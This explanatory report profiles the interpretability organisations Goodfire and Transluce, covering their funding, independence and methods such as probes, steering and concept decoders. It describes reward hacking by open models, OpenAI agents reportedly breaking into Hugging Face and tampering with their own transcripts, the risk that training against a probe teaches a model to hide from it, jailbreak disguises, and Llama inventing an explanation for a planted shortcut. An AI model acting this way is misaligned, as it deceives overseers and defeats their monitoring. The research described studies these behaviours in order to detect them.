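# Goodfire and Transluce: a company and a nonprofit that build tools for understanding AI models

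## The two organisations, their funding and their stated aims

Goodfire and Transluce build tools for finding out what AI models do and why. Goodfire, a venture-funded company in San Francisco, sells tools for reading and changing the internal workings of models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains AI systems to explain and test other AI systems. Both launched publicly in 2024. They draw on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs.

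The field exists because developers train a model rather than write its rules. They feed a flexible algorithm an enormous amount of data and adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Anyone with the finished model can see all of those numbers, but what they mean isn't recorded anywhere. Researchers disagree about how far this can change. Some hope to fully reverse-engineer a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Others think it is more realistic to aim for partial insight that is good enough for a particular job.

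Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold the ambitious view. In 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" because models are too messy. To guarantee that a model is not deceptive, he said, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the rest was too small to contain deception. He would rather test and monitor models with the partial tools that already work, and accept some chance of missing something.

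### Neurons, features and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many *neurons*, units that each give out one number, an *activation*, for each piece of input. Call the list of activations in one layer x. A toy case shows why such lists are hard to read. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and the model has to keep track of whether a text is about dogs, is about rain or is in French. With one neuron per concept, the third concept has nowhere to go. All three fit if each gets its own pattern across both neurons:

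| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| about dogs | 1 | 0 |
| about rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| in French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each row is a *feature*, a pattern of activations that stands for one recognisable concept. Neuron 1 reacts to dogs, rain and French, so a researcher who watched it alone would call it a *polysemantic neuron*, one that appears to respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 2 is positive only for rain and negative only for French, so it looks simpler to someone who counts each sign, or *neuron pole*, separately. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that real networks do the same on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho compared a model to a compression algorithm that squeezes the internet into a relatively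 small number of parameters. Overlap between features would be a result of that compression.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It first encodes the activations as a longer list, f, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The autoencoder learns W, b, D and c, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every non-zero entry in f so that the autoencoder represents each input with only a few features.

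In the toy case, the rows of W are the three patterns in the table, and b and c are zero. For a text about rain, x is (−0.5, 0.87), Wx is about (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and ReLU leaves f = (0, 1, 0). Only the rain feature is active, and multiplying the rain pattern by 1 gives back x. For a text about both dogs and rain, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). The autoencoder finds the right concepts, but the rebuilt activations are half the size they should be. The method relies on few features being present at once, and the features leave out whatever part of the model's working the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

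A sparse autoencoder learns features without researchers having to specify which concepts to look for. In Goodfire's pipeline, as Ho described it, a language model then works out what each feature represents. Ho also treats the share of a network that researchers can reconstruct as a score for the field to keep improving. This score is useful, but a feature can help reconstruct activations without representing anything a person could name.

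A *probe* is much simpler. A researcher collects inputs with and without some property, such as containing a harmful request, records the activations and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A probe for rain would learn to measure activity along the rain pattern and could ignore everything else in the layer. Nanda's team used probes to detect harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. The probes did very well on jailbreaks not used in training. The models' earlier layers still represented the harm even when the models went on to help. Nanda warned the podcast's listeners not to be too impressed, because few people have yet had the chance to deliberately attack a probe.

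Sparse autoencoders do better when researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda's favourite example is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. This was a success for the ambitious camp's main tool, but the task was limited and didn't require understanding the whole model.

### Goodfire

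Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, and Tom McGrath, its chief scientist. Ho had started RippleMatch, a recruiting company where Balsam was the founding engineer, and McGrath had set up the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its investors hold shares and hope for a return.

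Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's $7 million seed round in August 2024. The money was to hire engineers and researchers and improve the core technology, which Deng presented as a way for developers to debug and edit their models. In April 2025, when Goodfire was less than a year old, Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, this money would pay for more research and for Ember, the company's platform for reading and steering models.

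Anthropic took part in the 2025 round, and Ho told Sequoia Capital that he thought it was Anthropic's first investment. The announcement gives no figure for Anthropic's stake. In the announcement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into understandable ones. Anthropic has a strong interpretability team of its own, but Ho said the work needs a separate company because a lab mostly studies its own models, whereas an independent company can compare language, image and genomics models from many developers and offer a third party's view.

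Goodfire raised its largest round in February 2026, when B Capital led a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, though its list ends with "and others". The company had raised $207 million in eighteen months. Its pitch expanded from a debugging tool in 2024 to *intentional design* and scientific discovery by 2026. Intentional design is Goodfire's name for using interpretability to shape what a model learns during training. Scientific discovery means extracting knowledge from specialised models that human scientists do not yet have. Goodfire also promised to keep funding basic research.

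In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was especially interested in Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher whose essay on reading single neurons is disputed. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relayed a report that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way, which could mean more valuable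 to the world, to its shareholders or to both.

### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, the chief executive, runs an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, is a mentor at MIT and built an early large-scale system in which AI agents do interpretability research. Transluce has no shareholders and falls under 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It gives its registered name as Clarity AI Research Inc.

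Transluce's budget is much smaller than Goodfire's. In an appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and hoped to raise $2 million of it through the site. Goodfire's latest funding round was nearly fourteen times the $11 million target. Transluce planned to spend 60% of the money on scaling up its existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% on evaluating new models and risks of public concern. Governance work and new research directions would get 10% each, and overheads the remaining 5%.

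Transluce's main product is Docent, which helps people analyse the records that AI agents leave of their work. More than 25 organisations had used it by the time of the appeal. Earned revenue then made up about 20% of Transluce's funding, and the founders wanted to grow it into "a sustainable business". But Transluce is commercial only in a loose sense, because it has no investors to repay, and even if the tools never make much money, donors can still decide that they were worth funding.

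Transluce evaluates AI companies, so it matters who its donors are. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies themselves paid nothing, so it seems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Transluce lists as users of Docent, did not pay for it that year.

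The policy bars any funding that would give the funder editorial control. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if it says so publicly, but it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. It holds no shares in AI developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate that developer's systems. These rules deal fairly well with conflicts among staff but do less about dependence on donors. Well over a third of the 2025 revenue came from people who worked for two of the companies that Transluce is supposed to hold to account, and the wealth of many such people presumably rises and falls with their employer's value. The published share may also understate the financial tie to developers, since the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer at the time of the gift and so leaves out former employees who still own shares. However, the gifts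 came without conditions, and few nonprofits publish this much about their funders.

Both organisations have financial links to Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire and whose employees donated to Transluce. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, may be another link. He invested in Goodfire's 2026 round, and Transluce thanks Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy he co-founded, according to an unofficial copy of its *Our Purpose* page.

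In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Transluce among four outside groups that would examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, its tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and that it keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI can still ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

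### What each side expects to understand

Ho has made the boldest forecast. At the end of the interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, the host Sonya Huang asked whether and when researchers would confidently understand the features, circuits (groups of features that work together) and weights of a neural network. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and invited the hosts to hold him to it. Huang joked that this would be just in time for Goodfire's next round of funding. The joke was fair, because a founder who predicts that the central problem will be solved in three years also makes his company look like a good investment. Goodfire's next round came earlier, in February 2026.

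Ho was more guarded in the rest of the interview. He called the existing maps of models partial, and said that sparse autoencoders had "all sorts of flaws" and that Goodfire had not yet worked out how to edit a model precisely without side effects. He also thought that models might not end up being explained in terms of features and circuits, and that researchers might need a new idea of what a network's basic units are. The forecast therefore depends partly on a discovery that nobody has made yet, which makes its date hard to rely on.

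In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from about the same time, Ho wrote that "we can engineer frontier AI systems that are understandable", but gave no date for achieving this. He also conceded that success is not guaranteed and that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit". The essay explains his reasons better than the forecast does. Researchers keep finding orderly structure inside models. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and others found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Researchers can also measure and alter every part of a network, which no biologist can do with a brain. The methods improve with more computing power, and the field is young, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Ho's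 guess.

Nanda would probably not dispute the individual findings or the value of the access, which he also calls an enormous advantage. His doubt is about the parts of a model that remain unreadable. Each example in the essay is a part that turned out to be readable, and even a long list of these is little help in judging how much is still unreadable. For many purposes, the unreadable parts may not matter. Ho himself compared present-day AI to the early steam engine, which helped to start the Industrial Revolution before anyone understood thermodynamics, though steam engines also exploded. But the unreadable parts are the main obstacle to promising that a model contains nothing dangerous.

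In the letter that launched Transluce, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote that existing methods for understanding AI models depend too heavily on manual work by human researchers, and that companies building AI "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". They wanted tools that were scalable, meaning that AI systems would do most of the work of explanation, and open, so that outsiders could check them. They compared a person trying to understand a model to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of AI agents to "map all the crevasses" and pass back a sense of the whole. The letter was also partly an appeal for money, and closed by inviting readers to donate or help in other ways.

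Steinhardt and Schwettmann's aim in the letter, to map every crevasse, is ambitious, and they share Ho's faith in scale. They cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with a lot of data and computing power tend to beat methods that experts craft by hand. They differ from Ho on who would end up understanding the model. Ho wants a science of neural networks that lets people design models deliberately, and Goodfire now describes its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. Under Steinhardt and Schwettmann's plan, much of the understanding could stay inside the AI agents, which would answer people's questions. The plan therefore depends less on people understanding models and more on the agents being honest and accurate, which is one reason the founders put so much weight on public checking.

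Transluce has since shifted its emphasis towards behaviour. In its launch letter, it promised tools for both the internal representations and the behaviour of models. Two years later, its *Research* page describes "Oversight Foundation Models", specialised systems meant to be superhuman at testing other models and answering questions about what they do. They are part of the same line of work as its *oversight assistants*, AI systems trained to answer questions about another model's behaviour. This focus on behaviour is close to Nanda's pragmatism, and around the end of 2025 Nanda endorsed Transluce on its Manifund page, where the praise also helped to raise money. In the same appeal, Transluce said it might fail by building good tools that people use without changing how anyone understands AI, or by building a good oversight system but still falling behind the models it was meant to oversee.

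## Goodfire's products, from steering a model to shaping its training

When Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, it was selling Ember, a platform that let developers find features inside a trained model and turn them up or down. Developers usually correct a language model by rewriting its prompt, but a prompt that fixes one bad answer often causes another. Ember let them change the model's activations directly. By the end of 2024, Goodfire had mapped features in Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, and it later did the same for models of images and DNA.

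*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature in its activations while it runs. If x is the list of activations in one layer and d is the feature's pattern, steering replaces x with

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the feature. The later layers then use x′ instead of x.

In the earlier toy layer with two neurons, the pattern for dogs is (1, 0) and the pattern for rain is (−0.5, 0.87). If a developer adds the rain pattern to the activations for a text about dogs with α = 1, they become (0.5, 0.87), the same as for a text about both. With α = 2 they become (0, 1.74), and the sparse autoencoder detects rain but no dogs. The developer only wanted more rain, but because the two patterns overlap, adding too much of the rain pattern also removed the dogs.

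### Painting with features

Goodfire's best worked example of steering is Paint With Ember, an image editor from 2025. According to Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the editor runs on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. SDXL-Turbo divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, and one of its early layers determines the overall composition. The autoencoder represents each patch's activations in that layer with an average of about ten active features out of 10,240. To label a feature, Goodfire generated three pictures steered towards it and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describe them. Users could search the labels by keyword and click on a feature to paint with it.

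Hundreds of features are active across a typical picture, which is too many to handle one at a time. Goodfire groups them with a standard technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Let V be a table of feature strengths, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. The technique approximates V as the product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ WH

Each row of H is a concept (a weighted mix of features), and W records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. Three to eight concepts usually gave the most intuitive results. For one picture, the concepts were "galloping horse", "grassy field" and "background trees". When a user drags the horse to the left, the software moves the horse's entries in W to patches further left. In each of those patches, this amounts to adding αd, where d is the mix of feature patterns that makes up the horse. SDXL-Turbo then generates a matching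 picture, which it can do without a text prompt.

Some features were surprisingly general. A feature for putting one's hands to one's face in distress made a monkey use its paws and a Minecraft character use its block arms. But Goodfire found no single feature for a cat's head, which required a blend of many. The automatic labels for features that track position, such as the corners of a picture, were also often misleading. These faults don't matter much in an image editor, because the user can see at once whether the picture is right and try again. Steering a language model is riskier, because a side effect might only show up in a conversation that nobody thought to test.

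### From Ember to Silico

Customers needed more than a list of features. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview, Balsam said that a trained autoencoder is "where the work begins, not where it ends". McGrath said that the autoencoder only approximates the model, and that even when it finds a real unit of the model's computation, the label may be wrong. The usual way to label a feature was to show a language model examples that activated it, which McGrath called "a little primitive". McGrath would also steer the feature and follow its effects through the rest of the model, but nobody had yet got language models to do this by themselves.

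Silico, which replaced Ember as a Goodfire product, hands much of this work to an AI agent. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and learns from them over time. The customer also gets a workspace for training and debugging, with checks for problems such as undertraining and predictions that rely on quirks of the dataset. Goodfire sells versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. In MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, the company called Silico the first off-the-shelf tool of its kind for debugging every stage of development, from building a dataset to training the model.

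The intended buyer has changed too. Ember suited developers who build on a finished model, whereas Goodfire aims Silico at companies that train or fine-tune their own. There are fewer of these companies, but each has more to gain if Silico works, because a change in training could remove a fault permanently, while steering has to correct the model every time it runs. Customers have to request access, and Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* provide for a separate order form with each one. The product page lists no price.

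### Intentional design, and whether a model could learn to hide

Goodfire built Silico for intentional design, its plan for shaping what models learn. Goodfire thinks developers now feed data to a model and watch its overall scores, mostly without knowing why they change. It wants to give models more detailed feedback, including which parts of an answer were right.

Suppose that a developer wants a language model to stop inventing facts. The developer first trains a probe on answers with and without invented facts. The next step is to try the probe on fresh answers and find out what else sets it off. If it holds up, the developer can use it in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In the simplest version, the reward becomes

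R = r − λp

Here r is the ordinary reward, p is the probe's estimate of the chance that the answer contains an invented fact, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a persuasive answer with r = 1 and p = 0.8 scores 0.6. A duller answer with r = 0.9 and p = 0.1 scores 0.85, so training now favours the duller one. Finally, the developer measures invented facts with a method that doesn't rely on the probe. Goodfire combined interpretability with reinforcement learning in roughly this way and reported halving one language model's hallucinations.

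A model could lower p without becoming more honest. It could stop inventing facts, or it could keep inventing them while its activations shift to a pattern the probe doesn't measure, and the formula gives both the same reward. In the toy layer, a probe that measures activity along the rain pattern would read zero if training moved rain to another pattern. The fix would then have failed, and the developer could no longer use the probe to detect the failure. This would be worst for deception, where the model's outward behaviour is no guide and looking inside the model may be the only independent check.

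Goodfire's February 2026 announcement of its plans for intentional design did not address this objection. One partial safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, because training cannot rearrange the activations of a model it doesn't update. But the new model might still learn to write text that fools the copy. Another partial safeguard is to keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing.

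Another way to reduce the risk is to use the probe to find what is wrong with the training and then fix it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes, for example, pausing a run when the probe fires, or finding and repairing the broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating before training continues. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for keeping the probe from firing. A developer who keeps adjusting the tasks until the probe stops firing still selects for models that the probe can't read, but this pressure is much weaker than that of a direct reward.

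The evidence so far is inconclusive. The drop in hallucinations suggests that training against an internal signal can change behaviour as well as the signal. However, a hidden intention can't be checked against the world the way an invented fact can. Goodfire also notes that newer models seem better at controlling their written reasoning, and that some agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Activations may be harder for a model to disguise than text, but these cases of models hiding things in text are a reason for concern if developers start to train on activations routinely.

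### Probes for reward hacking

The agents that tampered with their transcripts belonged to OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. This was an extreme case of *reward hacking*, getting a high score in training or testing without doing what the task's designers wanted.

To see how common the problem is, Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. These rates are alarming, but they cover behaviour of very different seriousness. In typical cases, the model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory when told to solve the problem afresh. This is much less serious than breaking into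 another company, and a stricter definition of reward hacking would presumably give lower rates.

The researchers looked for an internal signal using simple synthetic examples of code. They used a method called difference in means, which averages the activations for each kind of example and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(x for cheating) − mean(x for honest work)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying a new list of activations by d, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score, which is higher when the activations look more like those for cheating.

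A direction found this way could easily reflect some accident of the examples, so the researchers searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone applies a speed test. Another was about a program for turning aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage looks much like the synthetic code, so the direction probably tracks the idea of gaming a measure. But both passages are about cheating, so the direction might also be active when a model only reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it. For that reason, "know" in the title should be in quotation marks, as it is elsewhere on Goodfire's page.

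Goodfire also reports that its probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model monitoring the agent's written reasoning missed. The probes should also take far less compute. A language model has to read the whole transcript, and Anthropic's recent investigation of its own security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A probe uses activations that the agent has already computed, so it adds roughly one multiplication per neuron at each point where it takes a reading.

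A probe's usefulness also depends on its false alarms, which matter more as cheating becomes rarer. For example, a probe might catch 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If half of 10,000 runs involve cheating, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones. If only 1% do, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so most of the follow-up work is wasted. A probe that is good enough to clean up today's training runs might therefore be poor at detecting cheating in a model that rarely cheats.

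For this work, Goodfire needed a good detector, which it could build without deeply understanding the models or knowing how a model decides to cheat and what it does with the idea afterwards. Nanda favours this sort of partial tool, but it has the weakness he warned of, because a probe that detects nothing doesn't prove that a model is honest.

### Tracing bad behaviour to the training data

Goodfire's work on Olmo, a language model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, came closer to intentional design and didn't involve training against a probe. Most developers release no more than a finished model, but Ai2 also publishes Olmo's training data, training recipes and copies of the model saved during training. Goodfire could therefore change one part of the training, repeat it and compare the result with the official version.

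The study concerned preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Olmo 3's preference dataset, Dolci, has hundreds of thousands of examples, and no one decides what a model will learn from the dataset as a whole. If the preferred response is the more compliant one in most pairs about a dangerous subject, the model may learn to comply with requests about that subject, even though each choice looked reasonable to whoever made it. Goodfire's researchers compared such a dataset to a program whose instructions nobody can simply read and debug.

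They developed predictive data debugging, a method for predicting, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or suppress. Preference training had made Olmo more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user framed a request for dangerous instructions as part of a story. The researchers traced part of this change to particular examples in Dolci, in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. They then tested whether targeted changes could reduce the harm while preserving Olmo's other gains. Ai2 presents the fixes as compatible with those gains.

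The method also found a change nobody had thought to look for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Though silly, this example is probably better evidence for the method than the harmful requests are, because no standard test covers it. Safety researchers already test for harmful requests and would have noticed that problem anyway.

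This result depended at least as much on access to the training data as on understanding the model. The researchers could connect a behaviour to its causes in the data without explaining the computation in between, and they could check the connection by changing the data. An outsider with only the finished model could not do this, but a company with its own model and full training records presumably could, which makes this kind of work a natural use for Silico.

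### Learning from a medical model

Scientific customers may already have a model that makes good predictions and want to know what those predictions are based on. Prima Mente, a healthcare company and one of Goodfire's first customers, has a model for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on fragment length. The existing scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length could help diagnose the disease.

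Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The finding is mainly about the model. Fragment length might differ between patients and healthy people because of the disease or because of, say, how clinics stored the samples, and a model would learn from either. Only tests on new patients can distinguish the two explanations. Still, the finding gives biologists a specific claim to test, which a diagnosis alone would not. An encouraging precedent is a paper McGrath co-wrote, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to a grandmaster.

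Even here, Goodfire only had to find what mattered most to one prediction. Reverse-engineering a whole model is much harder, and in 2025 Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that it would take "brand new techniques and new paradigms". McGrath said that Goodfire could not yet productively spend a million dollars on a single run to train an interpreter model, because it needed better methods more than computing power. One candidate is SPD, a method Goodfire developed that year. According to SiliconANGLE, it identifies components of a model that may have helped produce a response and removes them one at a time. If the response doesn't change, the component was not involved. The products described so far don't seem to depend on such a method succeeding, though Ho's forecast for 2028 probably does.

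### The talks with OpenAI

Goodfire's tools need access to a model's activations, which only the developer can grant for the most capable closed models. Both the reward-hacking study and the Olmo study used open models. The need for access may partly explain why OpenAI and Goodfire discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership" in the summer of 2026, according to The Information. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition at more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. A partnership of sorts followed in November, with Goodfire's embedded work at OpenAI.

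A sale to OpenAI would have given Goodfire's researchers some of the most capable models to study. It would also have weakened Ho's case for an independent company, since rival developers would have had good reason to stop sharing their models with an OpenAI subsidiary. Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, might not have welcomed OpenAI as the buyer.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether $5 billion was a good price, because Goodfire doesn't appear to have published any revenue figures. It names Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but a partner may contribute data, models or publicity and pay little or nothing.

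## Transluce's tools, which train AI systems to explain other AI systems

Transluce is counting on computing power to help people understand AI models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has about 2.3 million neurons, far too many for people to study by hand. But if another AI system can learn to explain a model, and a computer can score its explanations, researchers can improve those explanations the way developers improve any other AI system, with more data and training.

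Transluce started with single neurons. The method it released in October 2024 finds the passages of text that activate a neuron most strongly and has a language model describe what they have in common. Another model, the simulator, uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of a new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If a neuron responds to all kinds of weather, the description "words about rain" will score fairly well on a passage about a storm and badly on one about a heatwave. Transluce used high-scoring descriptions to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to explain neurons. This specialised model beat GPT-4, a general-purpose model that was probably much larger.

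Steinhardt took this result as evidence that oversight can improve without waiting for general progress in AI. In January 2026 he argued that many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to check, like the maths and coding problems on which models have improved fastest. For example, finding a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, but confirming that the prompt works is much easier. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) likewise proposed training specialised oversight agents on vast amounts of safety-relevant data so that they keep pace with the models they oversee. If this works, a nonprofit could build a first-rate overseer without building a frontier model. The argument is weaker for problems that are also hard to check, such as a cheat subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt hopes that an overseer can break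 these into simpler claims and check each one.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a system to directly answer questions about what a model is about to do, which descriptions of individual neurons don't reveal. An encoder turns the activations of the model under study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, into a short list of concepts. A decoder, which is itself a language model, reads the list and answers questions in English.

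If x is the list of activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), the encoder computes

f = TopK(Wx + b)

z = Ef

W has a row for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and E converts the result into a form the decoder can process like a word. The encoder is much like that of a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to help the decoder rather than to reconstruct x.

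The encoder selects concepts without access to the question, and the decoder can't recover anything the encoder leaves out because it has no access to x. In the toy layer with patterns for dogs, rain and French, an encoder limited to one concept would have to drop either dogs or rain from a text about both, and the decoder couldn't reliably answer questions about the dropped concept.

Training has two steps. In the first, the researchers cut passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder reads Llama's activations for the middle part, and the decoder has to predict the last part. Training minimises

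L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, z)

Here sₜ is the token at position t in the last part, p is the probability that the decoder gave it, and z now stands for the encoded concepts from the whole middle part. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the decoder gave it a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if the decoder gave it 10%. Any concept that makes the last part easier to predict therefore lowers the loss. The training data needs no labels, so the supply is almost unlimited. During a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing. An extra term in the loss, which nudges unused concepts towards the current activations, kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

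In the second step, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They trained it on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier system with the same kind of decoder but no encoder. LatentQA reads the activations in full, so reducing them to a short list lost little accuracy on this task.

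The harder tests concerned things Llama doesn't report about itself. In one, the researchers took 50 requests Llama normally refuses, such as how to build a bomb, and disguised each in three ways. They gave the decoder the activations from the prompt alone and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the disguise was a story about a lesson in a dream, the decoder named the harmful act 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, did so less than 30% of the time. When the disguise was a word game with three speakers, removing the short list more than tripled the decoder's score.

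In another test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it hadn't memorised, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder reported the hint far more often. But the version without the short list again did best, with LatentQA close behind. This is awkward, because the list lets a person inspect the basis of an answer.

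The researchers also added patterns for 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim, to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." The decoder named the added concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never trained on activations altered this way.

Performance on these tests mostly improved with more pretraining, consistent with the bet. However, the concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret at around 100 million tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook them, and a sparse autoencoder also found more relevant concepts in the test with "Hi." Increasing the number of active concepts didn't help much, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their training objective may be too easy. The plateau suggests that more computing power may not be enough without a better objective.

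### Can anyone trust the explainer?

Like the model it explains, the decoder is a neural network that nobody fully understands, and someone who uses it to check a model for deception could get answers that are plausible but false.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. In work that Anthropic published in 2025, an oracle identified a secret word that another model had been trained to hint at but never say. The oracles improved when they were trained on more data and on more varied data. In August 2026, Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which extends the method to models about 125 times as large as the Llama model in the decoder experiments.

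A larger oracle can still give false answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many of the apparent successes can be explained by what the researchers call text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to predict the tokens near an activation, so it can work out roughly what text the other model was reading and paraphrase it. An oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge.

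Those oracles were not Transluce's, but text inversion could also explain some of the decoder's results. The secret hint was in the prompt, and each jailbreak prompt contained the harmful act in some form. A decoder could report both by recovering the prompt's wording, without detecting how Llama would use them. One way to test this would be to include hints that Llama doesn't use and check whether the decoder still reports a shortcut. The test with "Hi." is better evidence because the message contains nothing about oceans or denim for the decoder to paraphrase.

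Transluce's reply to the general objection is that it scores explanations by what they predict. A false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, so training should make false explanations rarer. Huang and colleagues write that when an assistant succeeds at such a task, "its competence implies understanding". This is too strong, since an assistant can predict well by understanding the prompt rather than the model. The scores also cover only questions with known answers. Training rewarded the decoder for predicting text and for identifying what Llama assumed about users, but never for correctly explaining why Llama did something.

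The researchers nevertheless asked the decoder one such question: whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time, whereas Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually users' safety. For 48 of 50 harmful requests, one of the most active concepts in the encoder's list had a description that included legal contexts.

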